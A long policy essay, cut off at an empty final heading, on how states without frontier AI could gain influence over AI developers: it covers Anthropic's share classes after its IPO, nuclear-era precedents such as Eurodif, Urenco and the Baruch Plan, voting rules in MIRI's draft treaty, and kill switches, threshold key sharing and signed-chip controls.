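Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, has one of the largest state holdings in a frontier AI company. *‘IPO and beyond’* (Chong) reports that GIC invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic over three funding rounds, and that the stake was worth about $15 billion when Anthropic went public in November 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* puts GIC's share of the company at about 1%, citing an unnamed source. Anthropic's other backers include Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX (Singh, *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*).

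MGX has also invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The state funds of Qatar and Oman bought shares in xAI too. SpaceX, another Musk company, took over xAI in February 2026.

| Company | State-backed investors | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GIC, Temasek, MGX | A trust chooses four of the seven, and the founders can choose the other three |
| OpenAI | MGX | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation |
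| xAI, now part of SpaceX | MGX and the funds of Qatar and Oman | In effect, Musk |

No public report suggests that any of these funds got a board seat or a veto. Before Anthropic's listing, the American firm Spark Capital was the only venture investor known to have a seat on its board, according to The Business Times. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the board, although it owned only about 26% of the company after the October 2025 restructuring. OpenAI isn't planning to list before 2027 (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*), so it has not yet had to publish a prospectus with its full voting rules. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Musk.

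Norway has had votes in a frontier developer for longer than any of these states. Its sovereign wealth fund owns more than 1% of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, and has supported proposals to give every Alphabet share one vote. Google's two founders hold about half the votes through special shares, and the proposals have failed.

An investor without votes may still have some influence if the company needs more money from it. In a memo that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that Gulf investors could gain soft power through the implied promise of investing again. That power has probably shrunk, because Anthropic now needs their money much less. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026, before it raised about $100 billion more by going public (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,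 but has pared gains since* (2026)).

### What $10 billion buys at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that American companies file before listing, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | General votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% in total, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None | Yes |
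| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but it elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

If the Netherlands had spent $10 billion on Class A shares at the offer price of $83, which Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the sale closed, it would have got about 120 million shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says each founder had roughly 243 million Class A shares before the sale. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу* ("Anthropic's co-founders plan to sell some of their shares in the listing") puts each founder's remaining holding at about 3.2% of the class. These figures imply an estimated total of around 7.5 billion Class A shares, or 7.8 billion after Anthropic enlarged the offering.

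The Dutch would therefore own about 1.5% of Class A, which has 49.9% of the general vote. That would give them just under 0.8% of the general vote, less than half their share at the IMF. The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' 50.1% is always enough to choose all three. A majority of the seven founders directs how that 50.1% votes, so four people can outvote all the other shareholders combined. On the power index used for the IMF, the Dutch stake and every other Class A holding would have zero power.

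The trust elects the other four directors. Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that it has places for five trustees, who appoint their own successors by majority vote. Foreign governments have no right to propose a trustee. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would give a government one more group to persuade.

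Ordinary shares may become more useful after most of the founders leave. The Class F share would then disappear, and the Dutch stake would carry about 1.5% of the general votes, in elections that no single holder controlled. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Shareholders would therefore need several years to replace the directors they elect. The blogger thezvi expects the founders' control to outlast the period in which Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. The votes might therefore come too late to affect the most important decisions, as might the renegotiation that MacAskill schedules for after AGI.

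Even a much larger investment may not bring votes. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, mostly or entirely in non-voting Class N shares. Seven technology companies, including a subsidiary of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares when Anthropic listed. Zinner points out that several suppliers have contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A state that sells chips or electricity could ask for conditions in its supply contract, which might give it more influence than shares would.

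Class A holders have two modest legal protections. One is that Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, gives a class of shares its own vote on charter changes that would harm that class's rights. The founders therefore couldn't abolish the public's votes on their own, though the Dutch would need the support of many other holders to block such a change.

Shareholders can also sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. In a listed company of this kind, shareholders with at least $2 million of stock can sue to enforce that duty. At the offer price, that is about 24,000 shares, which even Chad could afford. The suit would probably fail, because Delaware courts rarely overrule directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest, but it could still draw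 attention to a decision the company would prefer to make quietly.

### Board seats and security reviews

A government that wanted more than ordinary votes could ask for a board seat. Anthropic's founders could give it one by voting for its candidate, but the US government might object through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for national security risks.

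A small purchase of listed shares usually falls outside the committee's powers. But the committee can review the purchase if the company has sensitive technology and the investor gets a board seat, the right to send an observer to board meetings, or access to confidential technical information. It can then set conditions, and the President can block the investment or order a sale. By late 2023, for example, US officials had forced a fund owned by Saudi Arabia's national oil company to sell its shares in Rain AI, an American start-up developing AI chips.

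The rights that would let a foreign government learn the most about a dangerous model are also the ones most likely to trigger a review. GIC may have found it easier to invest billions because it got so little control.

A board seat would have limits too, because a director owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders and, in a public benefit corporation, must also weigh the public purpose. A director nominated by the Dutch government couldn't simply follow instructions from The Hague or pass on the company's secrets. The director could still argue for delaying a release and vote against going ahead with it, which is more than any non-frontier state can do inside an American AI company now.

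### Iran's shares in Eurodif

Bostrom argues that established property rights may be more reliable than a new institution for governing AGI. If powerful people in many countries own shares, they all have a reason to oppose a government takeover. He would strengthen this protection with laws, treaties and data centres spread over several countries.

American law protects foreign shareholders' money fairly well, since the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but it doesn't guarantee them access to the company's products. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, already owned Anthropic shares in June 2026, but the US order against foreign access to Mythos covered Singapore like every other foreign country.

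Iran had a similar problem with Eurodif, a French-led company that enriched uranium for nuclear power stations. In 1975 Iran bought 40% of Sofidif, a holding company that owned 25% of Eurodif. This gave Iran an indirect stake of 10%, but a French state company owned the other 60% of Sofidif and could control how Sofidif voted in Eurodif. Iran also lent $1 billion towards the enrichment plant and expected to buy a tenth of its output.

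After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government abandoned most of the nuclear programme and stopped its payments. Iran later asked for the uranium, but France refused to supply it. The two countries settled in 1991, and France repaid the loan with interest. Iran remained an indirect shareholder but never received any enriched uranium.

Iran stopped paying first, so the Eurodif dispute wasn't a simple expropriation, but it is still a warning to governments that buy AI shares hoping to secure access to models. Courts and negotiators can work out how much the buyer is owed and get it repaid years later, but by then the buyer may have gone without fuel, or without a model that its hospitals and companies needed. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A state could similarly decide to build its own frontier AI if its shareholding arrangement broke down.

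Property rights are also least secure between hostile states. The United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. China might reasonably doubt that Washington would respect a 20% Chinese stake in an AGI company during a crisis over Taiwan, which weakens Bostrom's hope that owning shares would make rivals less inclined to race.

### Urenco's joint committee

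Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany chose a different arrangement when they founded Urenco, another uranium enrichment company. Their 1970 Treaty of Almelo created a Joint Committee in which each government has one vote and decisions must be unanimous. The company's managers run the business, but any of the three governments can veto committee decisions on matters such as security, safeguards, and transfers of the technology to other countries.

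The Dutch and British governments each own a third of Urenco. Two German energy companies own the remaining third, but the German government has the same vote on the committee as the other two. Its veto comes from the treaty, so it would keep it even if the energy companies sold their shares.

The committee has given the Netherlands, the smallest of the three countries, real influence. In the late 1970s, Dutch objections delayed plans to supply Brazil with enriched uranium while the Netherlands sought stricter controls on plutonium. The sale eventually went ahead, but the Dutch government could bargain over it before the uranium was shipped.

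The three countries that founded Urenco had all been developing the enrichment technology themselves, so each had something to offer the others. Iran brought money to Eurodif, and France had the technology. Most non-frontier states would be in Iran's position when they approached an American AI company. The Netherlands would have a better case for terms like Urenco's because of ASML.

An AI version could leave companies in charge of products and daily research, and give a committee of governments a vote on a few matters, such as releasing model weights or selling the company. The governments would need to sign the treaty before their funds invested, because a company that already has the money has less reason to accept their conditions.

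### Votes for those who can pay

Selling votes gives the most influence to people and countries that are already rich. Chad has only 0.06% of IMF votes. To match that percentage in Anthropic, it would have to buy about $750 million of shares, or roughly 4% of its annual GDP, and the founders could still outvote it.

Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but argues that they might have even less under a realistic alternative, such as a project run by the US government alone. A project run by the United Nations would include more people, but he thinks governments and investors with power today would have little reason to support it. It would also be slow to set up and would struggle to keep secrets if it hired staff from nearly 200 countries. Governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and let those people vote on how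 to use the shareholder votes.

He supports this by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everybody has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates the coefficient for global stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, it would be about 0.96, because the other 95.8% of the world's people would get nothing. By this measure, open investment is slightly more equal, even before governments tax the profits.

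The comparison is reasonable for profits, but Anthropic's share structure removes the advantage for votes. If seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes and the rest are distributed like global stock ownership, the coefficient for votes is between 0.95 and 0.96. By Bostrom's measure, that is about as unequal as nationalisation. A less concentrated share structure would spread votes more equally, but founders would have to agree to give up control.

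His argument about feasibility is stronger. Governments can buy shares today, but negotiating a treaty might take longer than building AGI. GIC's investment more than tripled in value. If donors had bought the same shares for the world's poorest countries, the gains could have paid for clinics and schools, which most Chadians might value more than a vote on a model's release.

Company law also lets a company give votes to holders who couldn't afford to buy them. Anthropic created the founders' Class F share and the trust's Class T share to give particular people control, and neither carries a claim on profits. A company could issue a similar share to a group of non-frontier states, which might elect one director or veto a short list of changes, such as removing the safety purpose from the charter. The US government got a "golden share" of this kind in US Steel in 2025, when it approved the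 company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. That share lets the government veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters.

Anthropic's board and founders could together create such a share, but they have little commercial reason to, and an American security review might block it. The share would also cover only one company, and Bostrom acknowledges that if one company withholds a harmful product, a competitor may sell it.

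## Who decides under treaties that restrict AI development

A treaty that limited every developer would stop one company from selling what another had held back. One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues hope almost every country will join and accept the same limits, but at the start only the United States and China would set those limits.

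### What the draft limits

Article IV sorts training runs by the number of calculations they use.

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report and no approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | A report in advance, plus written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

The ban on further training of existing models starts at 10^23 calculations. Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of measurement, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform 10^22 calculations in about a week, so many universities and mid-sized companies could reach the size that needs approval. The upper limit is below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, so both frontier states would have to stop training models that they can already build.

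Under the draft treaty, Chinese inspectors could refuse a training run in California, and American inspectors could refuse one in Shanghai. In this respect the draft is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their weapons. If the draft treaty worked, it would protect Chad from both countries' AI projects, even though Chad would have no vote.

### Two members with a veto each

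Article III creates an Executive Council and a technical body. The Council, whose first members are the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who runs the technical body. Any action by the Council needs the consent of all its members, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. On the power index used for the IMF, the United States and China are each decisive half the time, and every other country has zero power.

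If China and the United States disagree, the existing limits stay in place. This is a cautious default for a treaty that bans large training runs, but it works less well when the limits need tightening. The Director-General can lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either country alone could therefore end an emergency restriction by blocking that approval.

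A fixed limit gets looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the number of calculations needed for a given level of capability to a third of the previous year's number. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 calculations could produce a model that would have needed nine times as many two years earlier. The draft also bans research into better training methods, which should slow this down, but according to its commentary, some progress may be impossible to stop. The limit would then have to fall regularly to have the same effect, and either of two vetoes could block each cut.

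### A training run in the Netherlands

Suppose a group of Dutch hospitals wants to train a model that reads medical scans, using 10^23 calculations. That would take about ten weeks on sixteen H100s. Under Article IV, the run would go through these steps:

1. The Dutch government reports the run to the technical body, estimates its size, and gives staff access to the code and supervised access to the data.
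2. American and Chinese inspectors come to the data centre and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
3. Both sets of inspectors approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes.
4. The technical body can monitor the training, request copies of the model and order a pause.

Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors and doesn't limit their grounds for refusing. An American inspector could block the run to protect an American product from competition. The Netherlands could complain, and the United States would have five days to explain itself. But an unresolved complaint goes to the Executive Council, where the United States could apparently block a finding against itself. The hospitals' best hope might be a general exemption for medical models, which the Director-General can grant unless either Council member vetoes it.

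The Netherlands has no matching right over American or Chinese training runs. A seat on the Executive Council wouldn't give it one, because Article IV names the inspectors' countries instead of referring to the Council's members. Other articles also name the United States and China, giving them all the technical body's information and letting them place auditors in high-risk organisations. If India negotiated a seat, it would get a veto over the technical body but no right to approve a training run. India should ask the drafters to replace "the U.S. and the PRC" with "each member of the Executive Council" throughout the treaty.

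### What the other members get

Every member country would have a representative in the technical body's Research Controls division, which decides what research to restrict. This is the only seat the draft guarantees to Chad, and it could be useful. For example, the division might consider restricting a method for training a model on very little text, which might help speakers of Chadian languages but might also help somebody build a dangerous model with fewer chips. But the draft doesn't specify how the representatives would vote, and either Council member could veto the result.

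The Council may also invite selected countries to join its debates and give them sensitive information for those debates. All members can attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them. Only Council members pay for the regular budget, so Chad avoids the expense but can't claim a vote as a contributor.

Under Article XIV, the Council can amend the treaty by itself, even though the commentary describes "substantial support from the parties" as necessary. The United States and China could agree to require approval for much smaller training runs, and India would be bound even if it had not voted for the change. By contrast, an amendment to the NPT binds only the countries that ratify it.

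A country leaving the treaty must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and other equipment that could help build superintelligence, including advanced chip-making machines. For the Netherlands, that could include the machines ASML builds there. Even if it stayed in the treaty, the Netherlands would need American and Chinese consent to sell such a machine to South Korea. It would have less leverage than the allies in Belfield's joint project, who could threaten to withdraw their money, because leaving the treaty would mostly hurt the Netherlands itself.

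Taiwan would have even less influence, although it makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that it follow the treaty without signing it, as it does with the NPT. It would accept inspections but could not even recommend amendments.

### Does the Council resemble the IAEA Board?

The commentary says the Executive Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", meaning the IAEA Board. The two bodies have similar jobs, overseeing inspectors and appointing their head, but their decision rules are almost opposites.

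| | IAEA Board | MIRI's Executive Council at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 35, including 22 whom other states elect | The United States and China |
| Ordinary decisions | A majority of members voting | Both must agree |
| Head of the inspectors | The Board appoints, subject to the General Conference's approval | The Council appoints and can recall |
| Amendments | Two thirds of all members must accept | The Council decides |

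China voted against all four of the Board's recent resolutions on Iran, and under the Council's rule its votes would have blocked them.

The joint commissions that the United States and the Soviet Union set up under their missile treaties are a closer precedent. These commissions could act only when both sides agreed. Scher and colleagues draw on the treaties for their inspection rules. But the treaties limited only those two countries, while MIRI's draft would let two countries set limits for all the others too.

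The draft departs more significantly from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it cites as the source of the idea for challenge inspections. These are visits at short notice to suspicious sites, and any member can request one. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within twelve hours to stop it. Under MIRI's draft, it goes ahead only if its Council agrees unanimously, so the United States alone could block a visit to an American site.

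### Why only two members?

Scher and colleagues argue that the Council should reflect geopolitical reality, because no agreement would work without the United States and China. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If only those two countries paused, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

The first estimate is a good reason to give the United States and China each a veto. The second shows that they would soon need all the other countries, which is a reason to give those countries something too. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to join because of access to chips, American and Chinese influence and, if necessary, sanctions. That may be right about Chad, but India would be harder to pressure. India would be in its strongest position before signing, because leaving afterwards would mean losing its chips.

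Another reason is speed. If every member has a veto, a smaller group can change the rules more quickly as AI changes. But with twenty members and a two-thirds majority, fourteen willing governments could act before the United States and China agreed. The draft's fastest procedure, the Director-General's emergency power, would work equally well under a council of any size.

Finally, Scher and colleagues deliberately leave open who else should join the draft's Council, but suggest that states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" may get seats. The Netherlands and India could reasonably hope for one. But adding a member probably counts as a change to the governance structure, which both existing members would have to approve. They would have good reason to hesitate, because each new member would get a veto over everything from the budget to inspections. It is hard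 to imagine them giving one to a rotating African representative. A council with more than a few members would almost certainly need majority voting, so countries that want it to grow should negotiate the voting rule first.

### Wider bodies with vaguer rules

Other proposals would involve more countries but leave out most voting details. Ho and colleagues describe an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards and perhaps check whether governments follow them, but they don't give it a council, a majority rule or vetoes. They discuss the choice between wide membership and speed, and suggest that small groups of frontier or like-minded states may need to handle urgent risks first. They warn that starting with a small club may make it harder to enlist other states later. MIRI's two-member Council would run the same risk.

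Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, which test frontier models. When he wrote in 2024, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form the network. If the institutes agreed on how best to run a test and their governments then required that method at home, it would become an international standard. He doesn't specify seats or votes, so the countries with the best testers would probably have the most influence. The Netherlands could take part through the EU, but neither India nor Chad was in the network he describes. He also expects the agency to exclude China, one of the two frontier states, in which case its standards wouldn't limit China.

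A companion treaty, which Belfield calls the Secure Chips Agreement, would stop countries from importing large quantities of the best chips unless they complied with the agency's standards. He leaves open who would make the final judgement on compliance. The agreement needs only the few countries that supply the chips, so the Netherlands might help to judge India's compliance without India having any say over the Netherlands. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call this as unfair as the NPT.

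In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would, in Belfield's summary, certify whole jurisdictions instead of inspecting individual projects. A country without a certificate might be unable to sell AI products abroad, much as governments can ban flights from countries with poor air safety. Much would depend on the organisation's voting rule, as two of the bodies that inspired the proposal show.

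The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 members, which elect a council of 36 every three years. No country has a permanent seat, and Russia lost its seat in the 2022 election. The council adopts new safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all members object. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, has about 40 members and decides by consensus. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, many of which are not members. India and the Netherlands belong to both organisations. Chad votes in ICAO's elections but has no vote in the Task Force, which can still list it.

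### The Baruch Plan and the veto on punishment

Governments first argued about vetoes over a dangerous technology in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, license the rest and inspect every country. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

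Baruch also wanted punishment to be certain for any country that broke the rules. The UN Security Council was the natural body to impose it, but its five permanent members had vetoes. He therefore demanded that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan in the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. He refused to weaken the veto. The Security Council had eleven members and needed seven votes to act. The Soviet Union could count on only its own vote and Poland's, so without a veto it could expect to lose whenever the United States accused it of something.

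The Soviet Union had other reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan, which would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. Stalin was also building his own bomb, which his scientists tested in 1949, and he might not have accepted any plan that stopped him.

In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that the veto need not apply to the inspectors' daily work, but the two sides never agreed about punishment. The Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Netherlands, Brazil, Egypt and Mexico were among the ten, but they couldn't make the Soviet Union join, and in 1948 it vetoed the plan in the Security Council.

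Dean Acheson, a senior American official who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought Baruch's demand was a mistake. He reasoned that if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, and a vote in the Security Council wouldn't make that decision easier. This seems right. Baruch could also easily offer to give up the American veto on punishment because he expected the United States to have a majority. Neither the United States nor China could be sure of a majority in an AI council with many members today, so both would probably insist on a veto over their own punishment.

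MIRI's draft gives them that veto, and Article XII is meant to offset it. Any member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may, without a prior vote, take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. Chad formally has this right against the United States, but in practice only a very strong state could use it. If the United States bombed an Indian data centre by mistake, India could ask the Council to condemn the strike, but the United States could veto the request.

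Molotov's concession suggests that non-frontier states could make better use of their bargaining power by seeking an AI treaty in which no single state can veto inspections, while leaving the leading states their vetoes over sanctions. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, although none of them can stop a challenge inspection with its own vote. The precedent is weaker than this suggests, because Congress gave the American president the power to refuse an inspection that threatens national security, and no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Still, leading states have accepted a limit on their power to block inspections that they would never accept for sanctions.

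### Raising the limit

Suppose that three years after the treaty takes effect, the United States and China both want to raise the limit on training runs from 10^24 to 10^25 calculations. Their companies are pressing for better models, and both governments say safety research has improved enough to justify the change. Most other governments, including India's, the Netherlands' and Chad's, think the evidence for that is weak.

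Under MIRI's draft, the Director-General can propose the new limit, and it stands if neither leader vetoes it. If the Director-General refuses, the two leaders can appoint someone else or amend the treaty themselves. India can argue against the change if the two leaders invite it to the debate, and Chad can send a recommendation, but the limit goes up even if every other member objects. The Netherlands could keep a stricter limit at home, but that wouldn't protect it from a model trained in California.

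Suppose the treaty uses ICAO's rule instead, with 193 members and a council of 36 that includes the United States, China, India and the Netherlands but not Chad. Raising the limit takes 24 votes. If the two leaders and twelve governments that depend on one of them vote for the change, it gets fourteen votes and fails. The leaders would have to win over ten more governments, any of which could ask for something in return, such as the right to send its own experts to test the new models.

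If they succeeded, Chad and every other member would then have at least three months to object, and 97 objections would cancel the change. Silence counts as consent, so opponents would need to get 97 governments to object in time, which is difficult.

The drafters would also have to leave out ICAO's opt-out, which lets a country that finds an aviation standard impractical notify the organisation that it will follow its own rule. If the same opt-out applied to training limits, the United States and China could lose the vote and still raise their own limits immediately.

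They could also leave. The aviation treaty requires a year's notice, so losing a vote might delay them by only a year. MIRI's draft would require them to give up their chip clusters first, but it is hard to see who would enforce that against both at once. Under the wider council, they would have to break openly with most of the world. That might deter them, but the council couldn't hold them to the old limit.

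A smaller change to MIRI's draft might therefore be worth more than a seat on the Council. Both leaders could keep their vetoes, but a decision to loosen a limit would fail if a majority of members objected within three months. The leaders would lose only the power to relax the rules together. Scher and colleagues praise the requirement for Council consensus because it protects the limits from short-term pressure. That protection is weakest when Washington and Beijing face the same pressure at once, and the other members' objections would then be the only check left.

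## Physical controls that can back a vote

Even if most members of an AI treaty objected to a higher limit on training runs, the United States and China could ignore them, because the data centres are on their territory. A joint project would have the same problem. Suppose four founders in MacAskill's project vote to stop a new model from being deployed. The founder rule allows them to block it even though the United States has 52% of the votes. But if the model runs in Virginia and American staff hold its weights, the US government can deploy it anyway.

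Several proposals would make this harder by giving other states control over something the model needs to run, such as a data centre, a switch, part of a decryption key, or the chips.

### Data centres and switches in several countries

Forethought's draft treaty would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half on the territory of other founders. If the eight other founders split their half equally, each would host 6.25%. If the four that had blocked the deployment turned off everything they hosted, the project would lose only a quarter of its computing power, and a training run planned for three months would take about four. Even if all eight withdrew, the United States could finish the run in six months.

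Spreading one training run over several countries is also hard, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained small models across continents over ordinary internet connections, but it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier. If it can, it will also help companies hide forbidden runs by splitting them among many small data centres.

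MacAskill would add "kill switches" for the data centres, accessible to the leaders of all nine founding countries. They are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI. He doesn't say whether one founder could use them alone. If so, the Dutch prime minister could halt a training run that the Netherlands could not stop by voting, and a government could use the switch simply because it had lost a vote.

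If each founder has a shutdown switch that works alone, mistaken shutdowns become more likely, just as single vetoes make mistaken blocks more likely. If each of the nine founders wrongly wanted a shutdown in 5% of disputes, independently of the others, about 37% of disputes would lead to a mistaken shutdown. Requiring four founders to agree would reduce that to below 0.1%.

In a footnote to the newsletter version of the design, Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept these switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy its share if it thought others were breaking the agreement. Washington would find this easier to accept because no foreign government could shut down American chips. But a Dutch threat to destroy 6% of the project's chips wouldn't stop a training run. In a dispute over one safety test, the threat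 would also be hard to believe, because the Netherlands would lose billions of dollars' worth of its own equipment.

### Six keys out of nine

Under MacAskill's plan to split the encrypted weights among the nine founders, six must agree to unlock them. Any four founders can therefore block unlocking by refusing, since only five would be left. In general, under a "k of n" rule, k of the n holders must agree, so blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals.

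| Approvals needed from nine states | Refusals that block | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | Every state has a veto |
| 6 | 4 | A minority can block if it stays together |
| 5 | 5 | A majority decides |
| 1 | 9 | Any one state can give permission |

The footnotes suggest dividing the weights with Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979. In the simplest case, two holders must agree. Whoever divides the secret marks it as a number on the vertical axis of a graph, draws a random sloping line through it, and gives each holder a different point on the line. Any two holders can redraw the line and see where it crosses the axis. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. When six must agree, the method replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

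The founders would probably divide the short key that decrypts the weights rather than the weights, which are an enormous file. *TeeDAO* (2026) points out that in classic versions of the method, a stolen share stays valid indefinitely. A spy agency could therefore collect six shares over several years unless the founders regularly replaced them all.

Equal shares would also give the United States less power over the key than it has over the vote, because six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without it. To match the founder rule, the project could create twelve shares, give four to the United States and one to each of the other founders, and require nine to unlock the weights. The United States would then need five other founders, and the other eight together could not unlock the weights without it. India and Chad would hold no shares in either version because they aren't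 founders.

A more serious weakness is that a model normally has to be decrypted to run. Once six founders have unlocked the weights, the data centre's operator may be able to copy them, and the founders can't revoke their permission. The operator might also copy the weights during training, before anyone has encrypted them.

Researchers are working on two ways around this. One is to calculate with encrypted numbers. *HE-OFT* (2026) uses a method in which any large enough group of participants can decrypt the results, but nobody holds the whole key. Encrypted calculation is still far too slow for running a frontier model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) takes the other approach, which gives each participant only part of the model to run. The parts keep changing in ways that cancel out, so the model still works, but pieces that a thief collects at different times don't fit together.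 If each founder ran one part, the United States couldn't run the model alone. However, any founder could stop the model unless others had a copy of that founder's part.

### Chips that need several signatures

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the controls into the chips, a design called flexHEG for short. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes its two main components, a second processor that checks what the AI chip is doing against a set of rules and a sealed enclosure that protects the equipment against tampering. One rule might be that the chips can't take part in a training run above 10^24 calculations unless the model passes certain safety tests.

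Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how several states could control these rules:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores a public key for each approving state in the second processor. The processor can use it to check that state's digital signature, which nobody else can forge.
2. The states negotiate a change to the rules and sign it.
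3. The processor installs the new rules only if it finds enough valid signatures.
4. The rules expire after a set period, such as three months. If no valid update or extension has arrived by then, the chip locks down or returns to a simpler set of rules.

If American and Chinese data centres used only these chips, the two governments couldn't raise a training limit until enough other states had signed the change. They could leave the system by making unrestricted chips, but this would take time, and no country has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

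The designers would have to choose between giving each approving state a veto and requiring signatures from only k of the n states. Aarne and Petrie focus on a small group of major states or blocs, each with a veto. The veto would protect every approver from rules aimed at it. If a supermajority were enough, the others could slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country to force that country to share its technology. But with vetoes, the approver most willing to take risks limits how strict the rules can become, and each extra approver slows changes.

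A k-of-n rule would let cautious states tighten a limit over one government's objection. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes alone, which would restore their vetoes. A state might accept fewer votes if it couldn't tell whether it would be outvoted or would need protection from another state.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. Chad and its partners would then have a veto as strong as the American one. Chad's own influence would depend on how the group decided when to sign, but it would still be greater than under MIRI's two-member Council.

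Expiring rules make a refusal much more powerful. If every approver had to sign each renewal, one government could shut down all the chips by waiting. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. With only three approvers, however, two could still refuse an extension until the third gave them what they wanted. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such leverage if it led to a fairer distribution of benefits or better safety measures.

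If an extension needed only a few signatures, however, a group of states could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using those in some of their data centres. Keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers every update and will not sign two that conflict might prevent this.

### A fallback for basic uses

Aarne and Petrie also propose a baseline set of rules that would apply whenever the current ones expired, and they compare it to a bill of rights. Small groups of chips could still run anything, and larger groups might keep running models that the approvers had already found safe. For example, a Dutch hospital could keep using an approved model to read scans while governments argued about the next frontier training run.

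The baseline would reduce the damage from a deadlock. It would also make k-of-n approval easier to accept, because an outvoted state could use the baseline instead of adopting new rules it disliked. But the state would have to give up frontier research while using the baseline, which Aarne and Petrie think major states would still find unacceptable. They also expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions of the chips.

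A more lenient rule could apply to chips that countries already depend on. Aarne and Petrie suggest an operating licence that is valid if any one of several major states signs it, so the chips would stop only if all of them refused. If only the United States could sign, it could turn off data centres in the Netherlands, just as it cut off foreign access to Mythos in June 2026. Non-frontier states should therefore be wary of accepting remotely controlled chips before they know whose signatures count. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement for this reason.

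### What works in 2026

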